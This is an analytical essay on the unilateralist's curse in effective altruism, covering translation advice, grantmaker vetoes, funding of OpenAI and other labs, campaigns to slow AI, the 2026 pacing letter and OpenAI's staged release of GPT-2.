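80,000 Hours is a non-profit in the EA movement that advises people on using their careers to do good. Wiblin and Lempel (2018) wrote the first version of its guide *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, which has since been revised. The guide argues that well-meaning people can do the most damage when working on important and neglected problems, the ones 80,000 Hours most wants people to work on. People who enter a field early influence its reputation and first decisions, which may be hard to change later. 80,000 Hours' *New article* (2018), which announced the guide, predicted that cautious people, "the folks who least need this advice", would be the most likely to take it to heart.

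The current version lists six ways to do harm by accident: misjudging a project, damaging the field's reputation, drawing money and staff away from better work, locking in a poor strategy, discouraging others from trying the same thing, and making a group harder to coordinate. It presents the curse as an especially easy way to misjudge a project. It describes global health as fairly safe, because the field is large and people can often measure success. Policy and strategy for transformative AI may be the riskiest work it recommends, because success is hard to measure and people dispute whether the problem is real.

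The guide gives two rules for avoiding the curse. One tells readers to refrain when most of their field would disagree. The other tells them to consult informed people and drop the project if "a significant minority" expects it to do significant harm. The second rule requires fewer objectors but counts only people who expect harm. The guide stresses that there is little reason to stop just because someone finds a project unexciting.

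That distinction matters a lot in the basic model. Suppose a founder asks five people about a project worth +1 and gives up if two object. If people object whenever their estimate is below zero, the founder abandons this good project 18% of the time. If they object only when they expect harm of at least 1, the figure falls to about 0.5%. But under this stricter rule, they stop a project worth −1 only 81% of the time, instead of almost always.

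80,000 Hours thinks people should generally work in an area for one to three years before leading a high-stakes or independent project, and suggests starting at an established organization. This makes sense when newcomers can't tell which information is sensitive. But because established organizations choose whom to hire, it also gives them influence over who can start something later. 80,000 Hours allows exceptions in emergencies such as COVID-19, but says that people who struggle to find training or contacts may do better to stick to safer problems. That comes close to telling anyone those organizations turn down to stay out of the area.

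The guide's examples of harm support this caution unevenly. The usual example is Scared Straight, a programme that took American teenagers into prisons to frighten them away from crime. The guide doesn't claim that the programme's founders overrode their colleagues' objections, so the case is a better argument for testing projects than for deferring to a field. The collapse of FTX badly damaged the causes its founder had supported, but prosecutors charged him with fraud, which is different from honestly misjudging a project's value.

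80,000 Hours describes a smaller harm that it caused itself. In its early days, it promoted earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate). It wasn't confident that this was the best option, but the idea brought easy publicity. Many people still think earning to give is its main recommendation, although the organization has said several times that it isn't.

### The advice against rushing to translate

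That experience led Todd (2018) to argue, in *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages*, that most efforts to translate EA material should probably wait, and should wait longer for cultures that differ more from the English-speaking world. Todd had helped run 80,000 Hours' early publicity and had researched how EA might spread in China.

Todd was most worried about "lock-in", meaning that a bad first impression stays in websites and news articles for years. Good translation needs people who know both EA and the local culture well. The first Chinese name for effective altruism implied great self-sacrifice and sounded like a political ideology. He added that much of the English material was already out of date, and that mass outreach oversimplifies complicated ideas. He wanted organizers to talk to a few people at a time, build a community of about 100, and test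 written material on them before publishing it.

Todd's post doesn't mention the curse, but the situation resembles it, because one careless translator could create the first impression for everyone who reads that language. The lock-in argument can also favour acting early. In a talk on avoiding accidental harm, Dalton and Vollmer pointed out that being first does a lot of good if the next person would have done a worse job.

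The advice discouraged volunteers and local groups outside the English-speaking world, and several of them replied. A Czech organizer said his group's experience showed that waiting might not be worthwhile. He thought Todd underestimated how hard it was to build connections from abroad, since attending a conference in Oxford would have cost more than a month's disposable income from his academic job. He also feared that the post would put off the people best able to prevent a bad local movement. Todd answered that the Czech group had partly followed his approach, since its core members already knew the English material, and that it might have done even better by first building more expertise and connections. He also asked how accurately the press had portrayed EA.

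A member of the movement in Germany and Switzerland strongly agreed with Todd. Journalists there kept presenting EA as being about donating to charity, or as applying the philosopher Peter Singer's views, including those on infanticide. But publishers had translated Singer's book and another introduction, while much of the more advanced material remained in English, which could be an argument for translating more.

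A Chinese member living in the West also broadly agreed with Todd, but doubted that private conversations were a safe alternative. About ten years earlier, missionary friends had told this member that the police closely monitored their activities. Postponing a translation avoids one risk, but it may leave organizers relying on private conversations, which have their own risks.

*Translating EA online content* reported that by September 2022 there was still little EA material in German and none on longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority. It described the German-speaking community as the largest outside the English-speaking one. Todd's advice may have contributed to the gap. He later commented that he thought the advice had some influence, because people still often asked him about it, and that he might have been too negative about smaller countries with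 similar cultures. A shortage of money or translators could also explain the gap.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder, reversed the advice for most languages. In *Open Phil is seeking bilingual people to help translate web content*, Rose and Waldmann (2022) invited applications on its behalf. They agreed that political conditions made some languages risky, and said this downside risk might weigh significantly in their decisions, but they saw no reason to keep waiting in most cases. Of the four languages for which Todd had advised the longest delay, their list included Japanese, Russian and Arabic but not Chinese.

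Open Philanthropy made about 40 translation grants, worth around $950,000. It closed the programme to part-time translators in November 2023 because its staff lacked the time to run it, and began looking for people to organize translation full-time. A commenter had proposed delaying translation into some languages, chosen at random, to measure what the grants achieved. Rose declined because delay seemed a serious drawback and there were too few languages to give a clear result. Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell whether four years of caution prevented more harm than it caused.

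### How many people must say yes

The translation grants depended on one funder, but many projects have to satisfy several evaluators. The number who must agree affects whether good and harmful projects go ahead. The table assumes five evaluators with the same independent errors as before, and projects that are equally likely to be worth +1 or −1.

| Approvals needed | Good project fails | Harmful project goes ahead | Average gain per project |
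|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | Almost 0% | 58% | 0.21 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.3% | 18% | 0.41 |
| 3 of 5 | 3% | 3% | 0.47 |
| 4 of 5 | 18% | 0.3% | 0.41 |
| 5 of 5 | 58% | Almost 0% | 0.21 |

If all five evaluators have to agree, each has a veto, and the good project is rejected 58% of the time. A lone evaluator who is just as strict would reject it 16% of the time. If an applicant can instead approach five separate funders and needs only one to agree, the good project is almost always funded, but the harmful one is funded 58% of the time.

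Requiring unanimity therefore loses as much value as letting any one funder go ahead, if good and harmful projects are equally common and matter equally. Unanimity becomes the better rule when the harm is much larger. Evaluators would almost never approve a project worth −10 if they could see how harmful it was, so harm is more dangerous when it is hard to see. If the project does ten times the damage but evaluators still mistake it for a good one 16% of the time, letting any one funder go ahead produces an average loss of 2.39, while requiring unanimity produces an average gain of 0.21. This is the best argument for giving evaluators vetoes over projects that could do severe and hidden damage.

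### Policy projects and the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a small grantmaker run by EA Funds, gave many AI safety projects their first money. One applicant, weeatquince (2022), complained about vetoes of this kind in *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*. The applicant knew of five policy applications that looked competent, all of which the fund had rejected. Staff had said they set a higher bar for policy than for other work.

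Applicants reported being told that their projects carried high downside risks that the fund couldn't specify, or that an anonymous person had vetoed the grant. Others were told that they might succeed and then be hard to shut down if the fund changed its mind about them. weeatquince also pointed out that if different advisers veto different things, the combined bar can be much higher than any one adviser's, as the table shows.

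Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, replied that he was probably its most sceptical member on policy. He had seen several attempts to place capable people in government fail, and he thought one more weak policy project could do more harm than one more weak piece of technical research. Another participant in the discussion explained that a poor project can take up an official's attention and leave a bad impression, and that other people might stay away because they think somebody is already doing the work.

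Habryka added that nearly all policy applicants asked the fund not to publish a write-up, so it often referred good ones to private donors. The public list of grants therefore understates the support for policy. But this doesn't resolve the complaint about unexplained risks, because an applicant who is told only that a plan is dangerous can't correct a factual mistake or remove the dangerous part.

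In the fund's early years, one manager explained that any member could veto a recommendation. Later, the fund approved grants whose average score, on a scale from −5 to +5, passed a threshold. *Our grantmaking process* describes the same method at ARM Fund, a related fund for AI risk, where the threshold is likely to be between 2.5 and 3. ARM Fund also worries about "safety-washing", work that makes dangerous AI look safer than it is.

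Averaging scores uses more information than a veto, but one very low score can still decide the outcome. If four people give a project +4 and the fifth gives it −5 instead of 0, the average falls from 3.2 to 2.2 and the project is rejected. One LTFF manager avoided this by giving low but positive scores to projects that seemed only slightly harmful, so that more confident colleagues could outvote him or her.

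Some of the fund's caution had little to do with harm to the world. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, a 2026 announcement by its outgoing leadership, says that several of the most exciting grants, including grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy, created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the fund's host. Its author gradually came to consider only grants the host could comfortably handle. The author calls this a reasonable choice for the Centre, but a project rejected for this reason may pose no danger to anyone else.

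### Sharing negative assessments

When one funder turns down an applicant, the applicant can go to another, who may not know why the first refused. *Select examples of adverse selection*, by an LTFF grantmaker, warns new donors about this. A well-known project that still lacks money may have already failed several private reviews, so the projects that reach a new donor can be worse than average. A donor who leans towards funding everything that looks good then faces the problem of the unilateralist's curse.

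The grantmaker's anonymized examples include a research proposal that presented a common line of inquiry as new, and an applicant facing credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data. In another case, a different funder warned that a project's leader lacked the competence for a sensitive field. These are good reasons to refuse funding, but none of the examples describes harm done by a funded project. The grantmaker says funders mostly reject projects because the likely results don't justify the cost, which gives other donors much less reason to stay away than fear of harm would.

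Caution can delay funding unnecessarily. In one case, a grantmaker had minor concerns about an applicant and tried to investigate them, but another funder paid for the project first, apparently without the same checks. The grantmaker later followed up and was reasonably sure that none of the concerns had come true.

Donors can also wrongly assume that another funder would approve a project. Some told an LTFF manager that they had funded projects because they were confident the LTFF would, and they could do it faster. The manager found that the LTFF had already rejected several of these projects.

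Sharing every assessment would prevent that mistake, but the grantmaker gives several reasons against it. Some information is private, public criticism can humiliate applicants or deter good ones, and other funders might copy a subjective verdict. If four funders copied the first one's verdict, all five would be wrong 16% of the time, as often as a lone evaluator. If they instead shared and averaged their estimates, they would be wrong only about 1% of the time. A funder that tells others only that it rejected an application is therefore sharing its assessment in the least useful form.

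A commenter from Manifund, a platform where selected people make grants on their own judgement, doubted that preventing bad grants deserved much effort. The commenter pointed to early investors in companies, who accept many failures to avoid missing one enormous success. Another participant objected that an investor can lose only the money, while a bad grant can damage a whole field.

The reply was that the answer depends on the mix of projects. In one imaginary set of 100, one project is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 and the rest achieve nothing. In another, two are worth +1,000, three are worth −1,000 and the rest achieve nothing. Funding everything gains 600 in the first set and loses 1,000 in the second. A review that rejects every harmful project and half of the excellent ones would reduce the average gain in the first set to 500, but turn the loss in the second into an average gain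 of 1,000. The commenter believed that the best projects do more good than the worst do harm, but had no data to show it.

### Whether the curse applies to donations

In a 2017 discussion on the EA Forum, one participant argued that the curse doesn't apply to donations, because donors can give different amounts and their gifts add up. Once a scientist has published a secret, a second publication changes nothing, whereas a second donation can do further good. Donors are also as likely to give too little as too much, so their errors need not be in the same direction.

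An opponent replied with an example in which everyone knows that one charity produces 1 unit of good per dollar. A hundred others produce only 0.1, but they are hard to assess, and each donor makes independent errors about them. Most donors will find at least one of the hundred that looks better than the proven charity and give to it. If they pooled their information, they would all choose the proven one.

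The numbers support this if the errors are large. If a typical estimate is wrong by a factor of about 2.7, a donor has a 66% chance of judging at least one of the hundred better than the proven charity. If ten donors combined their estimates, this would almost never happen.

The first participant answered that this was the optimizer's curse, in which the option with the highest estimate is likely to be overrated. That is correct, since a lone donor would make the same mistake 66% of the time. The unilateralist's curse comes from having several people who can act, while the optimizer's curse can arise when one person chooses among several options. Donors can correct the optimizer's curse by trusting uncertain estimates less, without asking anyone's permission. The two participants disagreed about the name and how far the comparison went, but they agreed that vetoes were the wrong remedy. The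 opponent thought vetoes might suffer from an even worse version of the curse.

Each position suits a different kind of gift. Suppose a new project needs $100,000 and five donors are considering it. If each can give the full amount, the most optimistic donor decides, as in the original model. If each can give at most $35,000, three have to agree, which works like a majority vote. If each can give only $20,000, every donor has a veto.

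A new project often depends on a single grant, which is seldom true of an established charity. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the 2026 announcement of the LTFF's successor, says that a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot runs. The curse is therefore most relevant to the small grants that newcomers need, although a small pilot is easier to stop than a large organization.

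### Few funders and attempts to add more

Large projects usually have few funders to apply to. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving gave nearly seven times as much to AI safety in 2025 as the next-largest funder, and may give just under three times as much in 2026. The LTFF made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, totaling just under $35 million, about what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in an average month of 2025. The fund was not fully separate either, since Open Philanthropy for a time gave it two dollars for every dollar from other donors.

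According to *Longtermist Funders*, an automatically compiled wiki and so a weaker source, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave out $34.33 million in its 2025 round, 86% of it for AI safety. Most of the fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. A project that needs several million dollars can't realistically raise it from dozens of small donors, so one or two organizations may decide whether it happens.

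Independent funders sometimes fund a project that others have refused. FTX later funded one of the policy groups that the LTFF had rejected. A member of the prediction-market company Manifold recalled in the discussion of shared assessments that the start-up investor Y Combinator and an EA programme in the Bahamas had both turned the company down before the blogger Scott Alexander's grant programme funded it. These cases don't show how often such projects turn out well.

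Habryka started Lightcone Commons in 2026 to let several funders share evaluations without giving up their independence. Evaluators rank the projects, and each funder chooses whose rankings to follow and how much weight to give them. If several want the same project, they split the cost. *Closing the LTFF* reports that earlier programmes had used this method to distribute more than $100 million. An evaluator who dislikes a project can't veto it if a funder trusts someone else, but one optimistic funder can still go ahead.

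The first round was expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Its funders include Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's long-time backer. Some of the LTFF's managers planned to take part. The platform spreads decisions among more people than the LTFF did, but several of those people already had influence. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that many recipients would probably be friends or former colleagues of the people allocating the money.

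The Transformative AI Fund takes applications from anyone, whether or not the idea matches a funder's existing plans. It expects most grants to be below $150,000 and most projects to achieve little, with a few large successes making up for the rest. It started with about $1 million and promised its first quarterly report before the end of 2026. Such reports can show how funded projects turn out, but measuring what is lost through caution would also require following the applicants the fund rejects.

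## Different standards for critics and for lab founders

Funders who reject applicants for fear of harm also take large risks themselves. Sempere's charge of a double standard rests mainly on Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, which was treated as good judgement while ordinary members were told to beware of the curse. He also mentions Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic. His impression is that the movement's leaders want to stay in control until they trust people, and that they are slow to do so.

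### One button or a thousand

A reader of Sempere's blog answered with a thought experiment about a button that makes every mosquito disappear. If a thousand thoughtful people each have such a button and nobody has pressed one, anyone who feels tempted should wonder why the other 999 held back. If only one person has a button, there are no refusals to learn from, so that person should just judge whether the world would be better without mosquitoes.

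The reader argued that Moskovitz was in the second position when he funded OpenAI, because he was one of very few billionaires, perhaps the only one, who gave money on EA principles. By contrast, many people could use inflammatory tactics to campaign against AI. Since nobody had, anyone planning to do so should treat the others' inaction as a warning.

The model supports this distinction, but it takes very few peers to undo it. Suppose a grant is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and a lone funder, subject to the same errors as before, estimates it at +1. The odds are then 7.4 to 1 that the grant is good. If one other funder independently considered the grant and declined because their estimate was below zero, the odds fall to 1.4 to 1. If two declined, the odds become 3.8 to 1 that the grant is harmful.

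Sempere's figures suggest that few EA donors could match Moskovitz. Sempere counts $450 million from Open Philanthropy in 2021 and guesses that all other donors together gave less than $45 million. His complaint that one donor dominates EA therefore strengthens the reply to his complaint about the curse, though OpenAI also had backers outside EA.

### Was the funder alone?

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains the reasons for its grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. It was comfortable with the size of the grant partly because OpenAI had significant other funding.

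The grant therefore combined a donation with a board seat. Other people could give OpenAI money, and several already had, so the one-button reply doesn't work for the donation. It does work for the board seat, since perhaps only Open Philanthropy would have used a donation to get one and press for safety.

Moskovitz has defended the grant on nearly opposite grounds, playing down its harm because others would have funded OpenAI anyway. In an EA Forum discussion, he put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at effectively 0%. After rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he thought that without it OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round and created its for-profit company sooner, and that its other funders might have given more. The reader's defence, that nobody else could have made the decision, is consistent with this only if the money was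 replaceable but the board seat was not.

Another participant doubted that the money was so easy to replace. He compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million each, with perhaps a 1% chance that any ball is a breakthrough. On those invented figures, $30 million alone gives a 26% chance of a breakthrough. Adding $30 million to a laboratory that already has $100 million raises the chance from 63% to 73%, and adding it to one with $1 billion makes almost no difference. Moskovitz pointed out that OpenAI's original funders had in theory promised up to $1 billion. He also rejected the analogy, because he had sat on the board of another AI laboratory, Vicarious, and had seen investors respond to smaller signs of progress. He knows a lot about such deals, but he also has an obvious interest in concluding that his grant did not speed up AI.

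The board seat's effects are even harder to judge. Moskovitz says Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. Another participant recalled Ajeya Cotra saying that the seat had led to positive changes but that a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing them, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if $30 million mattered little to OpenAI, the real benefit of the grant was probably Open Philanthropy's public endorsement of it as an AI safety venture. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. If he was right about the benefit, more people could have provided it than the reader might have supposed, because respected safety researchers could also have endorsed OpenAI, and some may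 have decided not to.

### Why a lone funder still needs advice

Independent advice helps even a funder with no peers, for reasons unrelated to the curse. In the basic model, such a funder misjudges 16% of grants. If the funder averages their estimate with those of two advisers whose errors are independent, this falls to about 4%. If the errors of all three have a correlation of 0.8, as might happen among close friends who read the same things, it falls only to 14%.

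Open Philanthropy sought advice from OpenAI's leaders, other AI labs and safety organizations, and its own technical advisers. It disclosed that two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. The people who knew most about OpenAI were also the least independent. This doesn't show that the advice was bad, and the other organizations may have corrected any bias.

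The one-button reply does excuse powerful people from correcting for the number of peers. However, Armstrong's argument that people should show restraint when nobody else can correct their mistakes applies fully to a funder this large. Members of the movement who tell a newcomer to consult widely because of the curse should also tell a large funder to consult widely because of the stakes. Sempere's charge of a double standard is fair wherever they advise only the newcomer.

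### Founding OpenAI and the labs that followed

People in these communities have also cited the curse to criticize lab founders. In a 2023 discussion of the LessWrong post *Campaign for AI Safety*, a commenter told a new campaigner to talk to people before acting. The commenter gave Elon Musk as a cautionary example, saying that his determination to act before consulting anyone had led to the creation of OpenAI and apparently "sealed humanity's fate".

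Another commenter pointed out that there had been consultation. Months before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman, now its chief executive, arranged a dinner in Menlo Park to discuss starting an AI research organization. The guests included Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Chris Olah, Amodei and Christiano. The first commenter was glad to learn this but regretted that nobody from MIRI had attended. Amodei and Christiano later worked at OpenAI, so at least some of the guests were potential recruits, who tend to be enthusiasts.

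The problem is also worse for labs than in the model, because each new lab can do further harm by adding to the competition, unlike a second publication of the same secret. Suppose ten groups could each found a lab worth −1. The basic model gives an 82% chance that at least one goes ahead, and on average 1.6 of them do. If each lab does separate harm, the total depends on how many are founded, and the founder of the fifth can't say the damage is already done. But if the first lab did most of the damage by starting a race, later ones add less harm.

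Many companies are now racing to build AI. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*, employees of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Thinking Machines signed an open letter in July 2026. Founders of later labs can defend themselves by saying that somebody would build the technology anyway, or that they will build it more safely than others.

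### "Someone will build it anyway"

If others are certain to build a dangerous technology, no single founder determines whether it exists, so the curse is no reason for a founder to hold back. But by the same reasoning, the founder can't take credit for benefits the technology would have brought anyway.

Usually the founder can only say that others will probably build it. Let H be the harm from the technology, and q the chance that others build it if the founder does not. Let S be the harm that the founder prevents by building it more carefully, and R the extra harm from making rivals hurry. Founding the lab then changes the outcome by

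S − R − (1 − q)H

Suppose a technology would do 10 units of harm. If there is a 50% chance that others would build it anyway, a founder's greater care has to prevent at least 5 more units of harm than the race adds. If the chance is 90%, it has to prevent at least 1 more. Even if others are certain to build the technology, the founder's care has to prevent more harm than the race adds. The defence that others would build it anyway therefore lowers the standard a founder has to meet, but on its own it can't justify founding a lab.

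The curse still applies to the remaining 10%. In those cases everyone else has held back, possibly because they thought the technology would do great harm, and only the founder's decision brings it into existence.

The prediction can also be self-fulfilling. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace, an AI researcher, used simple games to question whether building AI is an arms race that everyone has to join. In one game, each of two sides can build AI, losing 1 if it does. If either side builds it, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which each side loses 10. If there is no disaster and only one side has built AI, that side takes 10 from the other. The table shows the average result for one side.

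| | The other side builds | The other side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| This side builds | −6 | −1 |
| This side holds back | −10 | 0 |

If the chance of disaster is below 45%, each side does better to build, regardless of what the other does. If it is above 90%, each does better to hold back, even if the other builds. Whether the other side "will build it anyway" matters only between those figures, where each side does best by copying the other. Both could then safely hold back if each expected the other to, but a false belief that the other will build can start a race that neither wants.

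Grace made up the payoffs, so the percentages are not estimates about real AI. Her players care only about their own side. An altruist who cared equally about both sides would never build in this game, because building adds cost and risk while the 10 units only move from one side to the other. To justify building, an altruist has to believe that the other side would do something worse with the technology.

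### A safer builder

The other defence is based on that belief. If the belief is right, a lab's value depends on who founds it, contrary to the model's assumption, and the case for the lab depends on evidence about the people who will run it.

There are good reasons why one careful lab might help. Forum participants have suggested that it could find a way to make AI systems safe and share it with its rivals, or produce convincing evidence that standard training methods are dangerous. It could also do better safety work without slowing down much, if good ideas and people to carry them out are scarcer than time.

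But a careful group doesn't always need to win a race to help in these ways. Grace built a spreadsheet model in which a group divides its effort between safety and capability. In one example, the opponent works only on capability, and the group would have no chance of finishing first if it worked only on safety. The opponent is also somewhat more likely to misuse its victory. The group should still choose safety, because the opponent will win and will get half the benefit of the group's safety work. Grace calls the model flawed and the result sensitive to its inputs, so it mainly shows that a safer group can't assume it should race.

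Every founder can believe that their own lab is the safer one. Suppose another lab would do net harm, with a true value of −1, and ten groups each misjudge their own merits by a typical amount. The founders who go ahead will be the ones who most overrate themselves. This is still the unilateralist's curse, but the error is about the builders instead of the technology. A founder can't correct this error by counting how many others declined, but can ask people who know the team well and have nothing to gain from the lab.

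Critics of Anthropic offer some evidence against its claim to be safer. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj quotes an account of Amodei's time at OpenAI, when he wanted to train a large language model on all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer. Some colleagues thought a more gradual approach would be more measured and predictable. Other leaders supported Amodei, who later left to found Anthropic. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* argues that the rapid growth of OpenAI's models and the founding of a "safety-first" competitor both sped up AI. The essay states that it is not a balanced analysis, and neither text can establish how fast rivals would have moved without Anthropic.

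*Mikhail Samin's shortform* accuses Anthropic of lobbying against regulation, including rules that would have required companies to adopt the kind of safety policies that labs adopt voluntarily. Samin also says that Anthropic mostly failed to support SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. If true, these claims count against the idea that a careful lab would use its position to restrain the others. He relies partly on private conversations between lobbyists and officials, which readers can't check.

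The founders have supplied stronger evidence about speed. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July open letter, states that each company "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They did not say that Anthropic is no safer than its rivals, but a safer lab that can't slow down alone can change how the work is done much more easily than how fast it happens. If the main danger is speed, founding the lab may have done little to reduce it and could have made it worse.

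### Proposals to slow AI before 2023

While these labs were growing, the people most worried about AI mostly dismissed or ignored the idea of slowing it down, at least in Grace's experience. She wrote in December 2022 that avoiding work that sped AI up was popular, however. She joked that they had spent fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superhuman AI, then rejected asking people not to build dangerous ones because that would mean coordinating too many people. She thought it wrong to apply such different standards of ambition to the two projects.

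She listed the reasons people had given her against slowing AI. Slowing it in the United States might let less careful countries win, and worldwide agreement seemed impossible. Some called a slowdown a betrayal of friends who worked at AI companies. Steven Byrnes, for example, predicted that attempts to slow research through regulation would fail and make AI researchers see the safety community as enemies.

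Grace replied that many of those researchers were worried too. In surveys, the typical machine-learning researcher gave AI about a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity, so she did not see asking for caution as an attack on them. She argued that if people feared AI companies would punish the safety community, they should say so instead of calling the proposal a betrayal. She also noted that societies often slow down valuable technologies. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterial infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

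Grace stressed that she knew only part of a large community. But a later reviewer of her essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, remembered a large shift in strategy around the time the essay appeared, which supports her account. The reviewer still thought their early hesitation about her proposal reflected something important.

Friendship with AI researchers and a dislike of opposing technology would have discouraged campaigners even if nobody had heard of the unilateralist's curse, but people did cite the curse once campaigns began.

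Nik Samoylov, who ran a market research company, announced his public awareness campaign in *Campaign for AI Safety* when its only members were himself and his wife. One commenter urged him to coordinate with the many people already thinking about the problem "rather than succumbing to unilateralist's curse". Others recommended a course on AI governance and asked how he would keep government research money from going to projects that only claimed to be about safety. Samoylov thanked them and said he would consult others.

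*Alistair's shortform* proposed direct action against AI companies, ranging from pickets and roadblocks to occupying offices and sabotaging computers. A respondent said this could be a "unilateralist-curse-type situation", because most people who considered blockading OpenAI might conclude that it would turn engineers against safety or spread a misleading picture of the problem, but a small minority could do it anyway. When Alistair asked whether the same argument applied to protests against fossil fuel companies, the respondent said it applied less, because experts widely agree that carbon emissions are harmful and, after so many climate protests, one more is unlikely to set the tone.

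This was a reasonable use of the idea, because the respondent named specific harms and the first protest against a company can shape how people see later ones. But if Grace was right that slowing AI was close to a taboo subject, many people may have stayed quiet to protect their friendships or reputations. Their silence would then be weak evidence about whether a campaign would do harm.

The campaigners went ahead despite the warnings. In *An update on the campaign for AI safety dot org*, a supporter who shared Samoylov's newsletter said the question of whether to do mass outreach was settled, because several groups had already started.

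The disagreement over public campaigning continued. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, complains that most AI policy organizations worry too much about respectability, when most politicians and members of the public have never heard of the danger. Alfour devised a plan for the campaign group ControlAI to tell them directly. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, lukeprog, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, takes nearly the opposite view, that most concrete progress came from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years. That view is a judgement about what works, which evidence could change, and it does not depend on the curse.

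Labs faced strong opposition in the same circles. One LessWrong user turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, partly to avoid signalling that another lab was a good idea. Others have argued that founding DeepMind was about as bad as founding OpenAI.

The objectors had less power over the labs than over the campaigners. Samoylov was asking forum readers for volunteers and money, so he could lose both if they had doubts, while a lab could find other investors. A newcomer who announces a plan on a forum also hears everybody's objections before acting, unlike founders who discuss theirs over dinner. These differences could make the warnings look one-sided even if every individual applied the same standard to campaigners and labs. They don't excuse Open Philanthropy, which could have withheld something OpenAI wanted but chose to provide it.

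### The 2026 calls to pace AI

By July 2026, lab employees were asking for ways to slow down. In *Pacing the Frontier*, they warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately setting the pace of AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 signatures on 28 July, and the total soon passed 1,200.

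Besides Anthropic's co-founders, the signatories listed by The Decoder include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; its chief research officer, Mark Chen; and senior figures at Meta and Google DeepMind. The blogger thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter as companies.

ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) described the letter as a call to slow AI development, but the letter's signatories asked only for the ability to slow it later. They also disagreed among themselves. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped any new controls would not become excessive. John Schulman of Thinking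 Machines wanted the labs to start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government got involved. Some staff were less patient, including the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in protest in September.

The signatories described a problem similar to the unilateralist's curse. If one lab slows down alone, the others can carry on, so the least worried lab sets the pace and competition pushes even the worried ones to keep up. Shared tools for slowing down would be a collective remedy of the kind Bostrom and colleagues recommend. Unlike the warnings to campaigners, they would also restrain the labs themselves.

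The established labs could also benefit from such tools. A limit on everybody's pace might preserve their lead, and they could probably meet expensive requirements more easily than a newcomer. Signing the letter required little of them, since it committed nobody to slow down. But automated research may be among the most valuable work the leading labs do, so a real limit on it would be a sacrifice. According to The Decoder, two non-profits also helped to organize the letter, including Encode, which OpenAI had earlier subpoenaed.

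Thezvi answers different objections. He complains that many opponents ignored the distinction between preparing to slow AI and slowing it now. The Indian Express discusses the letter alongside a separate dispute over open-weight models, which companies publish for anyone to run and modify. Restricting these models would protect established labs from competition much more directly than anything the letter requests.

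Whether pacing would protect the leading labs depends on the tools governments choose. A cap on the computing power that the largest companies use for automated research would hurt the leaders most, while a licence only they could afford would help keep others out.

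## Withholding AI models, from GPT-2 to the restricted releases of 2026

A lab that worries about a particular model can withhold it without waiting for international tools for pacing AI. OpenAI did this publicly in 2019 with GPT-2, a program that continued text by predicting the next word. Anyone with enough skill and computing power could undo that decision by building and publishing a copy.

### OpenAI's experiment

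In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced that the company would publish a version of GPT-2 less than a tenth of the full size. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped that fewer would do so at first, which would give the field time to discuss the problem.

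In *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane reports two further motives from interviews with OpenAI staff. They expected much more powerful models within a few years and wanted habits of caution in place by then. They had also seen Google researchers mention similar text generation, and wanted to frame the discussion before anyone else did.

Many researchers thought the announcement was meant as publicity. Shevlane explains that this suspicion is hard to avoid because a lab that calls its model newly dangerous is also claiming a breakthrough, in a field where researchers argue a great deal about credit.

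### The student who changed his mind

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had copied the full GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless somebody persuaded him not to. He had spent about 200 hours on the project and used free computing power from Google that he valued at about $43,000. He told Shevlane that he had seen OpenAI as "a big entity that's hoarding information", and that its secrecy made copying the model more attractive.

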